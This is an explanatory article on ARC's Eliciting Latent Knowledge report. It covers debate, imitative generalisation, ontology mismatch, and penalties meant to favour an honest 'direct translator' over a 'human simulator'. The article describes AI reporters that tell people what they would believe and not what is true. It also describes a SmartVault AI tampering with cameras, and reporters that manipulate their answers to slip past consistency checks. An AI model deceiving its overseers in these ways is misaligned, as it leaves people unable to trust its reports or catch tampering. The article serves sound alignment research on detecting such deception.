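*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, an August 2022 post on LessWrong, objected to the report's case against debate and iterated amplification (also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA). Its author had expected the report to show that these methods are fundamentally unsound, but found only that they might need a lot of computing power. The post argued that this has little to do with the vault, because the owner of a diamond is not in a race with anyone. In its comic example, a man loses his diamond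 after buying a cheap SmartVault instead of paying five times as much for one based on debate. The post also argued that a well-designed scheme would require enough computation for a reliable reporter, or would have AI systems debate the vault's actions instead of leaving the choice to an opaque system.

The objection is right about the example, and right that the counterexample leaves open whether debate and amplification are good enough for a developer who can afford them and has no reckless competitors. But the post's author thought cost could be crucial in the real world if leading AI companies see themselves as racing each other. The requirement therefore depends on a judgement about competition between developers, which the SmartVault story doesn't illustrate.

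Even with the limit, the claim about relative efficiency is only a possibility. ARC wrote that it "superficially looks plausible" and that a builder could try to refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but ARC did not see how a builder would do this. Whenever the builder asked whether people could discover some fact by a particular experiment, the breaker could say "no" without contradicting themselves. Under ARC's rules this uncertainty counts against the strategy, but it provides little evidence about how large the gap would be in practice.

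There is newer evidence that AI assistance can help a weaker judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on problems in code, logic and mathematics, with a stronger AI model debating and a weaker one judging. Debate outperformed consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, but only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. This result supports ARC's optimistic assumption that such methods can work, but it does not settle how much effort it would take to explain everything a large network has learned.

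Assistants might also collect better evidence instead of teaching people new concepts. Christiano had considered this in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A capable AI could build ingenious sensors, perhaps out of tiny machines. But to interpret the readings, people would have to ask the AI how they relate to the world, and they would then be relying on the same AI whose answers they needed to check. Christiano also wondered whether even a very clever assistant could do much more than build smaller and smaller cameras. He suspected that observation would either become so good that no attacker could fool it or give the honest reporter only a modest advantage.

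### Imitative generalisation

The third strategy is imitative generalisation, the algorithm in Christiano's earlier failure story about atoms. It is meant to close the efficiency gap by letting people benefit directly from gradient descent, which searches for the additions to human knowledge that would most improve their predictions. Beth Barnes explained the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, and called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

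Her example is a classifier for dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photos is on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photos are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. That rule fits the labelled photos just as well as the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", but it fails for huskies on grass. A person who read both rules would immediately find the second more believable, and imitative generalisation uses this judgement.

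Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling photos, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be the labelled photos and their labels. P_H stands for probabilities that a person would assign. The method looks for the instructions that maximise

log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The term on the left measures how plausible people find the instructions before they see the data. The sum measures how well people who follow the instructions would predict the known labels. Together they give the score from Bayes' rule, up to a constant. Suppose people find the description of the dog a thousand times more plausible than the rule about white pixels. Both fit the labelled photos equally well, so the sum is the same for each, and the description scores higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

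People couldn't judge every candidate set of instructions, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. In practice people would compare pairs of instructions or answers instead of stating probabilities. Once the search has found the best instructions, people use them to label photos from the new set, and a final network learns from these labels. The networks imitate people only on the kinds of cases they trained on. People carry the knowledge over from snow to grass, so the developer doesn't have to hope that a network will generalise the right way.

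For the vault, z becomes a change to the human Bayes net. The procedure learns to predict what people, with AI assistance, would forecast after adopting any given change. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts of the video, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. The search may use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would have taken. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, it gives people the best model that this much computation can find, even if they could never have discovered it through science. They then use the model to operate the vault and label the results. A reporter limited to what people could feasibly learn through science would get some of those labels wrong.

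It is unclear what form such a change should take. Written instructions are hard to search over because gradient descent works on quantities that can be adjusted gradually. Writing down everything a vision network has learned would also take an extremely long text, and Barnes doubted that text could tell people how to predict protein folding. She proposed instead that z be a neural network with annotations, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge whether the annotations make sense. If a "snow detector" could activate the "husky detector" without any input from ears, tail or coat, they would reject the label "husky".

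The annotated network also lets people leave some parts unexplained. A blind person labelling photos from written instructions alone would have to work through the pixels one by one, but a network that already detects floppy ears and fluffy coats makes the task manageable. Barnes left open whether every network has a version that people can understand well enough to use all of its knowledge. ARC set the technical difficulties aside and asked what would happen if the search succeeded.

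### When the best model has no diamond in it

ARC hoped that the search would add to the human model without changing its familiar parts. People might learn how transistors behave while "diamond" and "robber" kept their old meanings. But the search selects for accurate forecasts of the video, and the model that forecasts best may have no variable for a diamond. It might also keep a variable with that name but change what it stands for, which could be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted this model could forecast the video extremely well and still be unable to label anything except the video.

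Developers could try using gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, so that the rest of the human model stays intact. ARC did not rely on this because it wanted a solution for the case where AI systems quickly develop broad, incomprehensible models that are extremely useful.

The counterexample depends on an ontology mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues discussed several kinds. The simplest is a difference in physics. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects and ordinary fluids while the AI represents atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. ARC found this a useful mental picture but did not think it very likely. If it did happen, science might well do better than gradient descent, since people could track how the new structures make up the old ones, and the correct translation would probably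 be fairly easy to pick out.

A mismatch can also arise when the AI uses higher-level abstractions that people lack. It might make long-term predictions about a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. These principles could in theory be translated into facts about individuals, and the AI would still predict well what individuals say. But a reporter trained on questions about individuals might learn to repeat what a person would conclude. ARC did not say how likely it considered this kind of mismatch.

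ARC worried most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. General rules for thinking might be inseparable from particular beliefs, or the AI might reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no clear hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues noted that researchers could recognise some structures and computations in the large language models of 2021, but not many others. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find. They also thought it possible that some of the models' thinking was alien and had no short explanation, and that this would get worse as the models surpassed human abilities.

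ARC could describe the physics mismatch much more precisely than the messy one. Its worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Whether a cell is alive at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive now. The predictor tracks possible histories of all the cells. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects. For example, when a difference of five in the count moves across the blocks, they infer an object that travels diagonally.

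Let h be a history of the cells and P(h) the probability that the predictor gives it after taking the observations into account. Someone asks whether a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. The probabilities that the two reporters give are

Direct translator: Σ P(h) × [h contains the object's cell pattern there]

Human simulator: Σ P(h) × P_H(the object is there | the counts that h produces)

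The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. To use the upper formula, the reporter needs a description of the pattern of cells that makes up each object. The lower formula requires only the counts and a model of how people interpret them. If an unfamiliar arrangement of cells produces the same counts as the object, the human simulator reports that the object is present and the direct translator does not.

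The mismatch that ARC could describe precisely is of a kind it thought unlikely, and the messy kind it feared most is hard to describe. Imitative generalisation still fails under ARC's rules, because one coherent case of failure is enough, but this limits what can be inferred from the counterexample about real systems. ARC also found the optimistic view that AI will think in familiar concepts plausible, but thought nobody knew enough to be confident in it.

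In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considered an AI that fills the world with tiny machines that people have no concept of. He tentatively thought that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand, such as a loss of control over their own decisions. A reporter that translates honestly could describe those consequences without explaining the machines.

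For the same reason, not every human concept needs a counterpart in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues imagined people who believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the virus produces the pattern that people call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. But ARC would not use this as a counterexample, since miasma is too vague a concept to make many answers clearly wrong. The counterexample needs a concept as definite as "the diamond is in the room" that the AI's model represents only indirectly. Friedl and colleagues asked what an honest answer would be when the concept corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

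### Being handed the code of our own universe

ARC thought a practical method was still possible, even though people could not discover the predictor's model through science and could not use it if they adopted it. People don't have to discover the model, because training has already produced it, and they can watch it run.

Christiano and colleagues compared this to living in a simulation whose alien creators hand over its code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the results into video, so people can watch themselves walking around and talking. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to work out the rules on its own. With the code, people could look for the parts that correspond to everyday things, and they might need only a few years to find the right correspondence, which might then "click into place". If people could recognise the correct match so easily,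 developers could perhaps turn their judgement into a loss function and train a reporter with it.

ARC wanted a description of how people would recognise the right feature in any model that the breaker might propose, and did not accept the bare claim that they would. Developers would never have to carry out this procedure in full, but ARC wanted to be convinced that a team of people with AI assistants could, given enough time. Without such a description, the strategy again assumes that people can tell the right feature from the wrong one.

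In his earlier post, Christiano had tried to state one such test: the correct translation should map similar situations in the AI's model to similar situations in the human's model. In the post's example of the hacked camera, a perfect hack closely resembles one that leaves a small visible flaw. The direct translator treats both as hacks, but the human simulator recognises only the flawed one, so a tiny change in the AI's model produces a large change in the human's. Christiano found the idea appealing but could not make it work, because developers would need to know which states of the AI's model are similar in the relevant sense. He saw no good way to learn this except from the video, which is how the human simulator gets its answers.

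The analogy makes it plausible that a correct match exists and that people could find it, but it does not show that the correct match would look different from a convincing false one, especially in a messy model with no short explanation. People could still label some examples and search for a reporter that fits them, but they might again find a human simulator, this time one that reasons with the best model people can understand.

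## December 2021: why penalties on the reporter did not exclude it either

If two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can label, developers can still try to choose between them by how they produce those answers. A theorem about perfect labels by Friedl and colleagues later gave a formal reason to try this. When better data failed, Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties on the reporter, based on its size, its running time, which parts of the predictor it reads, how many other predictors it would work with, and whether its answers about different situations are consistent with each other.

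Each penalty is a regulariser, a term added to the quantity that training reduces. If R is the penalty and λ its strength, training now minimises

error on the labelled questions + λ × R(reporter)

ARC assumed that the labels contain no mistakes, so the direct translator and the human simulator have the same error, and training favors whichever has the lower penalty, R. The builder wins if R is lower for the direct translator whatever the predictor is like, so the breaker needs only one plausible predictor for which the direct translator's R is higher.

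### Penalising size

The human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, a procedure for drawing inferences in it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. The direct translator needs only a recipe for computing each human concept from the predictor's variables. It doesn't have to know how diamonds, robbers and cameras affect one another, because the predictor has already worked that out. The translator could therefore be the smaller program, and a penalty on size might select it. ARC's example adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters:

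R = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_k²

Stopping the training early has a similar effect, and ARC thought one counterexample would defeat essentially all such variants. A builder could favor the translator further by training a reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model. An honest answer to even one question would be useful, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

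But the simulator's size depends on the human model, which stays the same no matter how large the predictor becomes. The translator's size depends on how far the predictor's variables are from human concepts, and Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper bound on that distance. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator is fairly small. It gets larger if the predictor represents molecules, larger again for atoms, and larger still for fields. At some point it may be larger than a full model of how people reason.

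ARC admitted that this example was not very realistic and that physics cannot have endless layers. But it thought other kinds of ontology mismatch could have the same effect, and that translation might already be complicated for the deep learning models of 2021.

The comparison also puts the simulator at a disadvantage by counting a complete human model toward its size. A predictor that forecasts people's behaviour probably contains such a model already, and a reporter trained alongside it could reuse that model while adding little to its own size. ARC mostly left this out of its counterexamples because preventing the reuse would not solve the problem. A simulator that builds its own human model can still be smaller than the translator.

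### The Game of Life worked through

ARC made the argument precise with an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. In the example, people see only cell counts. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the sensor readings, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

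From their counts of 1,000-by-1,000 blocks, people have worked out a theory of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Forms when two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
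| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves straight at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for counts that people find confusing. They can still use the theory to ask and answer definite questions, such as how many Es a certain rectangle will contain at step 95.

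Each familiar object is a particular arrangement of cells. D, for example, is a five-cell pattern called a glider. Christiano and colleagues assumed that steps such as reading off the counts can be specified briefly. The size comparison is then between the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's theory of objects.

With a five-cell glider, the list is very short and the penalty favours the translator. The breaker therefore imagines a world in which people recognise much larger objects, such as huge "spaceships" (patterns that travel across the grid). The list of patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the theory grows more slowly because a larger spaceship is still one object with a size, a speed and a direction.

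To illustrate the crossover with invented figures, suppose there are five patterns of n cells each and the translator stores one bit per cell, or 5n bits in total. Suppose also that the human theory takes 20,000 bits, plus 50 × log₂ n bits because larger objects need longer numbers to describe them.

| Cells per pattern (n) | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 20,232 |
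| 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,498 |
| 4,120 | 20,600 | 20,600 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 20,830 |

A penalty on size favours the simulator above about 4,120 cells. If the human theory took 40,000 bits instead of 20,000, the crossover would still occur, at about 8,130 cells.

The linear growth, and therefore the counterexample, requires patterns that do not compress well. If a spaceship of a million cells consists of a few parts repeated many times, the translator could store only the parts and the instructions for assembling them.

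*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano in 2021, describes what could happen to people who rely on the simulator. They see the cell counts of even larger squares, ten million cells on a side, and distinguish gliders, unchanging "still life" and churning "soup". To protect a glider, they surround it with thick walls of still life. An adversary converts part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count to look like still life, and can then divert the glider. A reporter that reasons from the counts reports that the wall is intact, while the direct translator reports that part of it is soup.

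### Penalising computation time

A penalty can also target the work a reporter does:

R = time the reporter takes to answer the question

The simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one simple question. The translator can also be slow if the predictor is large, even though it seems to need only a lookup. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on many of them, even a fast operation on each takes a long time in total. In the Game of Life, for example, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern, so its time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. ARC assumed that people's observations would become coarser as the objects got larger, so the simulator's time would grow more slowly.

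The builder has a better reply here than in the case of size. A simulator that does the best inference it can has no fixed running time, because harder questions take longer. The translator can reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done. If the training questions are hard enough, the time saved might grow with the predictor and keep the translator faster than the simulator.

The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions don't require very hard inference in the human model. Decrypting a message would be hard enough, but the predictor may be unable to do it either, and then both reporters fail. The builder needs questions that the predictor has effectively solved but that still take a lot of computation to answer by reasoning in human terms, and people must be able to label the answers correctly. Direct translation must also be an easier way to save time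 than any shortcut that could be added to the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues did not know how to build such a dataset but could not rule it out. They wrote that this counterexample offers "much more hope" than the earlier ones, and left the idea open for further research.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A "speed prior" is a preference for fast programs. Hubinger argued that a strong enough speed prior selects a lookup table that has memorised the training answers and can't usefully answer new questions. Preventing this requires penalising size as well, but the translator may be so much larger than the simulator that its speed advantage doesn't make up for the difference. Hubinger had found many terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a size penalty.

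A preference for speed can cause trouble even without a lookup table. In one of Hubinger's examples, a network learns to model spheres bouncing around in a box. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A preference for simplicity leads to a general rule for collisions between any two spheres, while a preference for speed leads to a program that checks only neighbouring pairs and fails once the spheres have mixed. Hubinger acknowledged that more varied training data would help, but a reporter chosen for its speed on easy questions might take similar shortcuts.

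How serious this is depends on how one measures time. A commenter under the post noted that a table is not always the fastest program if one counts circuit depth, the number of logic gates a signal passes through in sequence. Finding one of n entries takes a depth of about log n, and a very simple rule can be faster. Hubinger replied that few realistic tasks are that simple. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also notes that the case for reusing the predictor's inference depends on what exactly the penalty counts. Hubinger thought the best option might be circuit size, the total number of gates, which limits program size and computation together, so the balance between them doesn't have to be set by hand. There was no clear reason to expect circuit size to strike the right balance for ELK, but Hubinger had no strong reason to expect it to fail.

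### Penalising the use of late variables

The third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted video comes last, since the predictor has no reason to continue once it has one. The human simulator needs the video, whereas the translator can read the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes on the way. A builder could therefore let the reporter choose which activations to read and charge it for all the work behind them:

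R = computation needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads + computation by the reporter itself

Without the second term, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and then repeat the predictor's work at no charge.

Suppose the video lasts 20 minutes (the times here are invented). At minute 8 a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. At minute 19 the screen rips, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. If the predictor simulates events in order, the translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" once the simulation reaches minute 8. The human simulator can't determine what a person will believe at the end until the simulation reaches minute 19.

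The breaker changes the order of events. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera at minute 2, so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. The robber will steal the diamond at minute 8, but only if nobody will be able to tell. At minute 2 it is therefore already settled that a person watching the video will not believe there was a theft, even though it is not yet settled whether there will be one.

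A reporter could exploit this by looking for an argument that either the diamond will be safe or the human will believe it is safe, and answering "yes" as soon as it finds one. If each further variable in an enormous predictor takes a lot of computation, even a small chance of stopping early justifies a long search for such arguments. In the robber's case, this reporter stops at minute 2 and gives the wrong answer, while the translator has to continue to minute 8. Training can produce this reporter only if the shortcut saves time on some training examples. That could happen when the diamond does stay where it is and it becomes clear early on that the video will look fine.

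In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals and received 197, some of which tried to repair this penalty. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes one proposal that gives the reporter a small fixed set of activations for each question, so that it cannot select activations while computing its answer. This would work if the predictor always stored a given kind of fact in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of sentences in some internal language, with each fact's position depending on the order in which the predictor recorded it. The reporter would then have to search for the facts it needs, and the builder would face the robber's counterexample again.

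### Penalising reporters that work with other predictors

The direct translator is tailored to a particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which works only if those variables have the expected meanings. With most other predictors, it would produce gibberish. The human simulator needs to find only the actions and the two parts of the video, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents these in the same way. This suggests penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors.

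Nobody can count them directly, so Christiano and colleagues proposed to search for the simplest one. Let θ stand for the parameters of a predictor, and let

L(θ) = implausibility of the reporter's answers when it reads predictor θ + size of θ

The penalty is then

R = size of the reporter + L(actual predictor) − lowest L(θ) found by the search

One proposal penalizes the reporter for its size and the predictor for any complexity beyond what the reporter requires. The idea is that a translator's parameters can also help specify the predictor, because someone who knows the human model and how the two models correspond already knows a lot about the predictor.

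Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor has size 1,000, the translator 400 and the simulator 50. A penalty on size alone favours the simulator. Now suppose the translator works with no predictor simpler than the real one, while the simulator also works with a crude one of size 100, and the answers are equally plausible in each case. If the penalty also adds the difference in size between the real predictor and the simplest one the reporter works with, the translator's penalty is 400 + 0 = 400 and the simulator's is 50 + 900 = 950, which favours the translator.

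The breaker responds with a simulator that has memorised the predictor. Before each answer, the simulator checks a random part of the predictor against its stored copy and answers nonsense if they differ. It therefore works with only one predictor and avoids the penalty for working with others. With the numbers above, its total would be 50 + 1,000 = 1,050, still more than the translator's. But if the predictor has a short description of size 30, the total falls to 80, while the translator may still need 400.

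A predictor can have a short description and still run a very large computation. In the Game of Life, the same few rules apply to every cell on a vast grid, but a translator may still need a long list of cell patterns. A realistic predictor takes much more to describe, because the description must also cover how the world starts out, including what people are like. ARC did not consider the question completely settled, but it doubted that this extra length would rescue the penalty, because the human simulator captures the part of the predictor that concerns people just as well as the translator does.

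The search also needs a demanding test of plausibility. If people judge only answers about videos the predictor itself generates, a trivial predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens can pass with almost any reporter. It would then be hard to reward the translator for being specific to the real predictor. ARC thought people would also have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay in place once it is there.

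Two prize entries proposed penalising any reporter that could easily be changed to work with many predictors, even if it did not already do so. This would catch the memorising simulator, because its check is easy to remove. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simulator's program could be scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it would be as hard as writing a new one. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the translator.

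### Penalising answers that do not fit together

The penalties described so far each apply to one situation at a time. A human simulator produces the most convincing account it can of each situation, without regard to its accounts of others. Developers could run the predictor on many inputs and look for patterns that reveal the simulator.

One prize entry used the same idea as Christiano's earlier test, that a reporter's answers should not jump when the situation barely changes. The obvious way to measure how much the situation has changed is to compare the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that if the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the activations even though it describes a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then often jump when the activations had barely changed.

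Christiano and colleagues worked out a subtler check based on what they called strange correlations. In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. On average, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

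Some of the vault's actions have a property X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, that seems innocent but corrupts nearby memory and helps the vault tamper with the camera. The predictor accounts for this effect and assigns a 49 per cent chance of tampering given X. People can notice X but don't understand its significance, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent. Both models also include a 1 per cent chance of a real defence, so when X is present, the predictor assigns about a 50 per cent chance that the diamond will look safe, while people assign about 2 per cent.

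The human simulator takes the video from the predictor and its interpretation from people. A person who sees a safe diamond considers tampering and a real defence equally likely explanations. The simulator's overall probability of tampering, given X, is therefore

P_H(tampering | X, diamond looks safe) × P_AI(diamond looks safe | X) ≈ 50% × 50% = 25%

It reaches about 25 per cent for a real defence in the same way. But it almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video. In the human model, both happen with probability 1% × 1% = 0.01%, which is about 0.5 per cent of the cases in which the diamond looks safe. Multiplying by the predictor's 50 per cent gives about 0.25 per cent. (ARC's appendix prints 0.5 per cent here, but the method in its own footnote gives half that.)

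| Given X | Tampering | Real defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

In the translator's answers, the two events are independent. The simulator reports both together about 25 times less often than independence would imply, although nothing in the predictor's model makes them exclude each other. In reality the events might not be fully independent, for example if the vault has the resources for only one of them. ARC argued that the simulator would still show a stronger negative correlation than the translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. When people overestimate it, the simulator's correlation shifts in the positive direction.

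To use this, developers would ask the reporter four yes-or-no questions about many inputs: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show which way the human model is wrong about X, and so which correlation to penalise. In general form,

R = how implausible people find the distribution of the reporter's answers across many inputs

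A bad reporter can respond by starting from the simulator's answers, looking for properties whose correlation would expose it, and changing its answers to push the correlation the other way while keeping the video the same. Choosing which way to push requires information about where the human model goes wrong, and getting it seems to require many runs of the predictor, which take a lot of compute. ARC suggested using an intermediate model instead. Suppose the human model has N variables, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10¹² × N. The intermediate model may be good enough to reveal people's mistakes. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of it take two millionths as much compute as one run of the predictor.

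This cheating reporter might even look more consistent than an honest one, because the human model contains errors that an honest reporter does not hide. In an example from *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people who have never heard of glider guns (patterns that emit gliders indefinitely) would see almost no chance of a billion gliders emerging from soup. An honest reporter that predicts a billion gliders would therefore fail a plausibility test.

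The same source shows how a simple consistency condition can go wrong. Let C translate a state of the predictor's model into a state of the human model, let P′ move the predictor's model one step forward, and let P do the same for the human model. It seems reasonable to require that

P(C(s′)) = C(P′(s′))

so that translating and then moving forward gives the same result as moving forward and then translating. But a translation that maps every state to an empty grid meets this condition perfectly, since an empty grid stays empty.

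ARC had a general reason to expect that some way to cheat consistency checks always exists. If none did, the checks could establish the truth on their own, whereas choosing between consistent stories usually also seems to require a preference for simple ones. But ARC called its argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight" and thought some check might well give the translator a large advantage. If developers choose the inputs at random, the reporter is like a suspect who doesn't know what the other suspects are being asked. In complexity theory, a questioner can verify far more claims with two provers who cannot communicate than with one, because keeping two separate stories consistent can be extremely hard. Answering honestly might likewise be the easiest way for the reporter to pass.

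### When translation is expensive

All five penalties favour the direct translator if translation is simple. But the penalty on the simulator depends mainly on people, whom the breaker can hold fixed, while the penalty on the translator depends on the predictor, which the breaker is free to design. A larger predictor makes the translator bigger and slower, and makes it easier to find out what people will believe than what is true. If the predictor is also easy to describe, it is easy to memorise. In an enormous predictor, even an elaborate strategy for faking consistency can incur a comparatively small penalty. To win with any of these penalties, the builder would have to prove some limit on how complicated translation can become.

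One prize proposal tried to keep translation simple by having developers train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise the difference between one reporter and the next. With the first, simple predictor, direct translation might well be the easiest way to answer. With each later predictor, a small update to the translator should incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulating people.

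The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor may acquire a new way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, it might at first reason in terms of gliders, then begin to simulate individual cells too and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell model starts with very little weight, the translator immediately needs a whole new dictionary for it. Adding a human simulator for the cell model could incur a smaller penalty than adding that dictionary, and the reporter's honesty would then depend on which model the predictor was using.

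Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that penalties could work. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator. By the end of the report, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty remained.

ARC also considered what to do if the best reporter under some penalty was dishonest but used direct translation as one of its steps. The reporter that stops early in the robber's case might be like this, since it has to detect when the diamond really is safe. Developers could then try to extract that step with imitative generalisation. People would learn the reporter's translation and its shortcuts in a form they could use, apply both to score well in training, and leave out the shortcuts when they wanted true answers.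 ARC thought it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that penalties could be improved enough to produce such reporters.

Another idea was to shrink the translator by letting it omit details. It could store a few facts about diamond, for instance that it is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from the earth's mantle, instead of a diamond's exact arrangement of quarks. A search would then find the arrangement that fits those facts. This might remove the Game of Life counterexample, where storing patterns in full makes the translator large. But the facts have to rule out "whatever people would take for a diamond", and ARC did not know whether a short description could do that.

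If Christiano and colleagues had to deploy a powerful AI in a hurry, they would vary the labels, train many reporters under different combinations of these penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter flagged tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails is most likely to fail by repeating what a person would believe, so they would trust one that reports a danger people cannot see, even if none of the others do. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

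## What the report refused to assume about representations, and what it kept

All five penalties on the reporter would have a good chance of working if the predictor's variables were always simple to translate into human concepts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who trace how a trained network computes its outputs, might hope to show that this is true. Developers could then extract a predictor's latent knowledge without training a reporter.

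Christiano and colleagues discussed this hope in an appendix. They wanted to know how complicated the interpretations would have to become, and how researchers, or the tools they build, would decide which interpretation is correct. Their reasons for not assuming favourable answers are spread over the appendix and several footnotes. Put in order, they make the following argument:

1. A method for ELK has to work for every plausible predictor.
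2. In some plausible predictors, a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the activations, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself.
3. If interpretations can be that complicated, many of them will fit every answer that people can check, including some that make up the structure people are looking for.
4. People who want to read the predictor therefore need criteria for choosing between interpretations.
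5. If somebody could state these criteria in full, developers could train a reporter with them, so the criteria would already be a plausible solution to ELK. If nobody can, there is no assurance that the same methods will work on a more powerful predictor.

Assuming that people can read the predictor is a poor starting point for solving ELK, because it either presupposes a solution or relies on a property that some plausible predictors may lack.

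The argument is weak when a single neuron represents the diamond, because developers could find that neuron and check its connections. ARC was concerned about predictors that have no such neuron.

### How a reporter can make up an interpretation

Complicated interpretations are a problem because many of them can fit the same labels. As an invented example, suppose a predictor sums up each situation in 20 activations, each either on or off, so it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible internal states. People label 10,000 of these states according to whether the diamond is in the room, which leaves 1,038,576 unlabeled. If an interpretation can be any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every state, then 2 to the power of 1,038,576 different rules fit all the labels.

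If developers knew that the right rule was a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, they would start with fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ candidates. With 10,000 varied labels, they could expect to eliminate nearly all the rules that often go wrong in similar situations. A rule that reads what a person would believe could still fit the labels, but developers would have far fewer rules to worry about.

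One critic of the ELK report used mathematical logic to reach a related conclusion. The critic treated the answers people give in training as a set of sentences, the predictor's internals as a collection of objects, and the reporter as a dictionary that links words to those objects. Training selects a dictionary that makes people's answers true, but many dictionaries may do this. The intended one links "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds, while a scrambled one might link it to what the predictor uses to represent eggs and shift the other words to match.

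A scrambled dictionary that makes the training answers true also makes true everything that follows logically from them, so some new questions won't expose it. The critic expected more data and a preference for simple dictionaries to expose many scrambled ones, since few things in the world have exactly the same structure. But a reporter could also work out what a person would answer and then construct a dictionary that makes this answer true. It would then follow its dictionary faithfully and still only repeat what people already believe. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is true under some interpretation.

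The theorem gives the argument limited support, because it guarantees only that some collection of objects makes the sentences true, and a given network might not contain a suitable collection. The critic also idealised the network as operating on tidy propositions, and conceded that the reporter sounds contrived, since a reporter that can predict what the person would say has no obvious need for a dictionary. The argument still shows that a reporter can give the same answers as its teacher without having found what the predictor's variables mean.

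Evidence that a reporter uses the predictor's internals would not prove that it reports what the predictor knows, either. In response to several prize entries, the Alignment Research Center described a reporter that uses the internal state as a "random seed", a starting value for making random choices. A person who watches the video may be unsure what happened because several possible worlds fit what they saw. The reporter uses the internal state to pick one of these worlds, with the probabilities the person would give them. Its answers change with the predictor's internals but reveal nothing about what the predictor has worked out beyond the video. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, this method is also much simpler and faster than translation.

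### Criteria for choosing between interpretations

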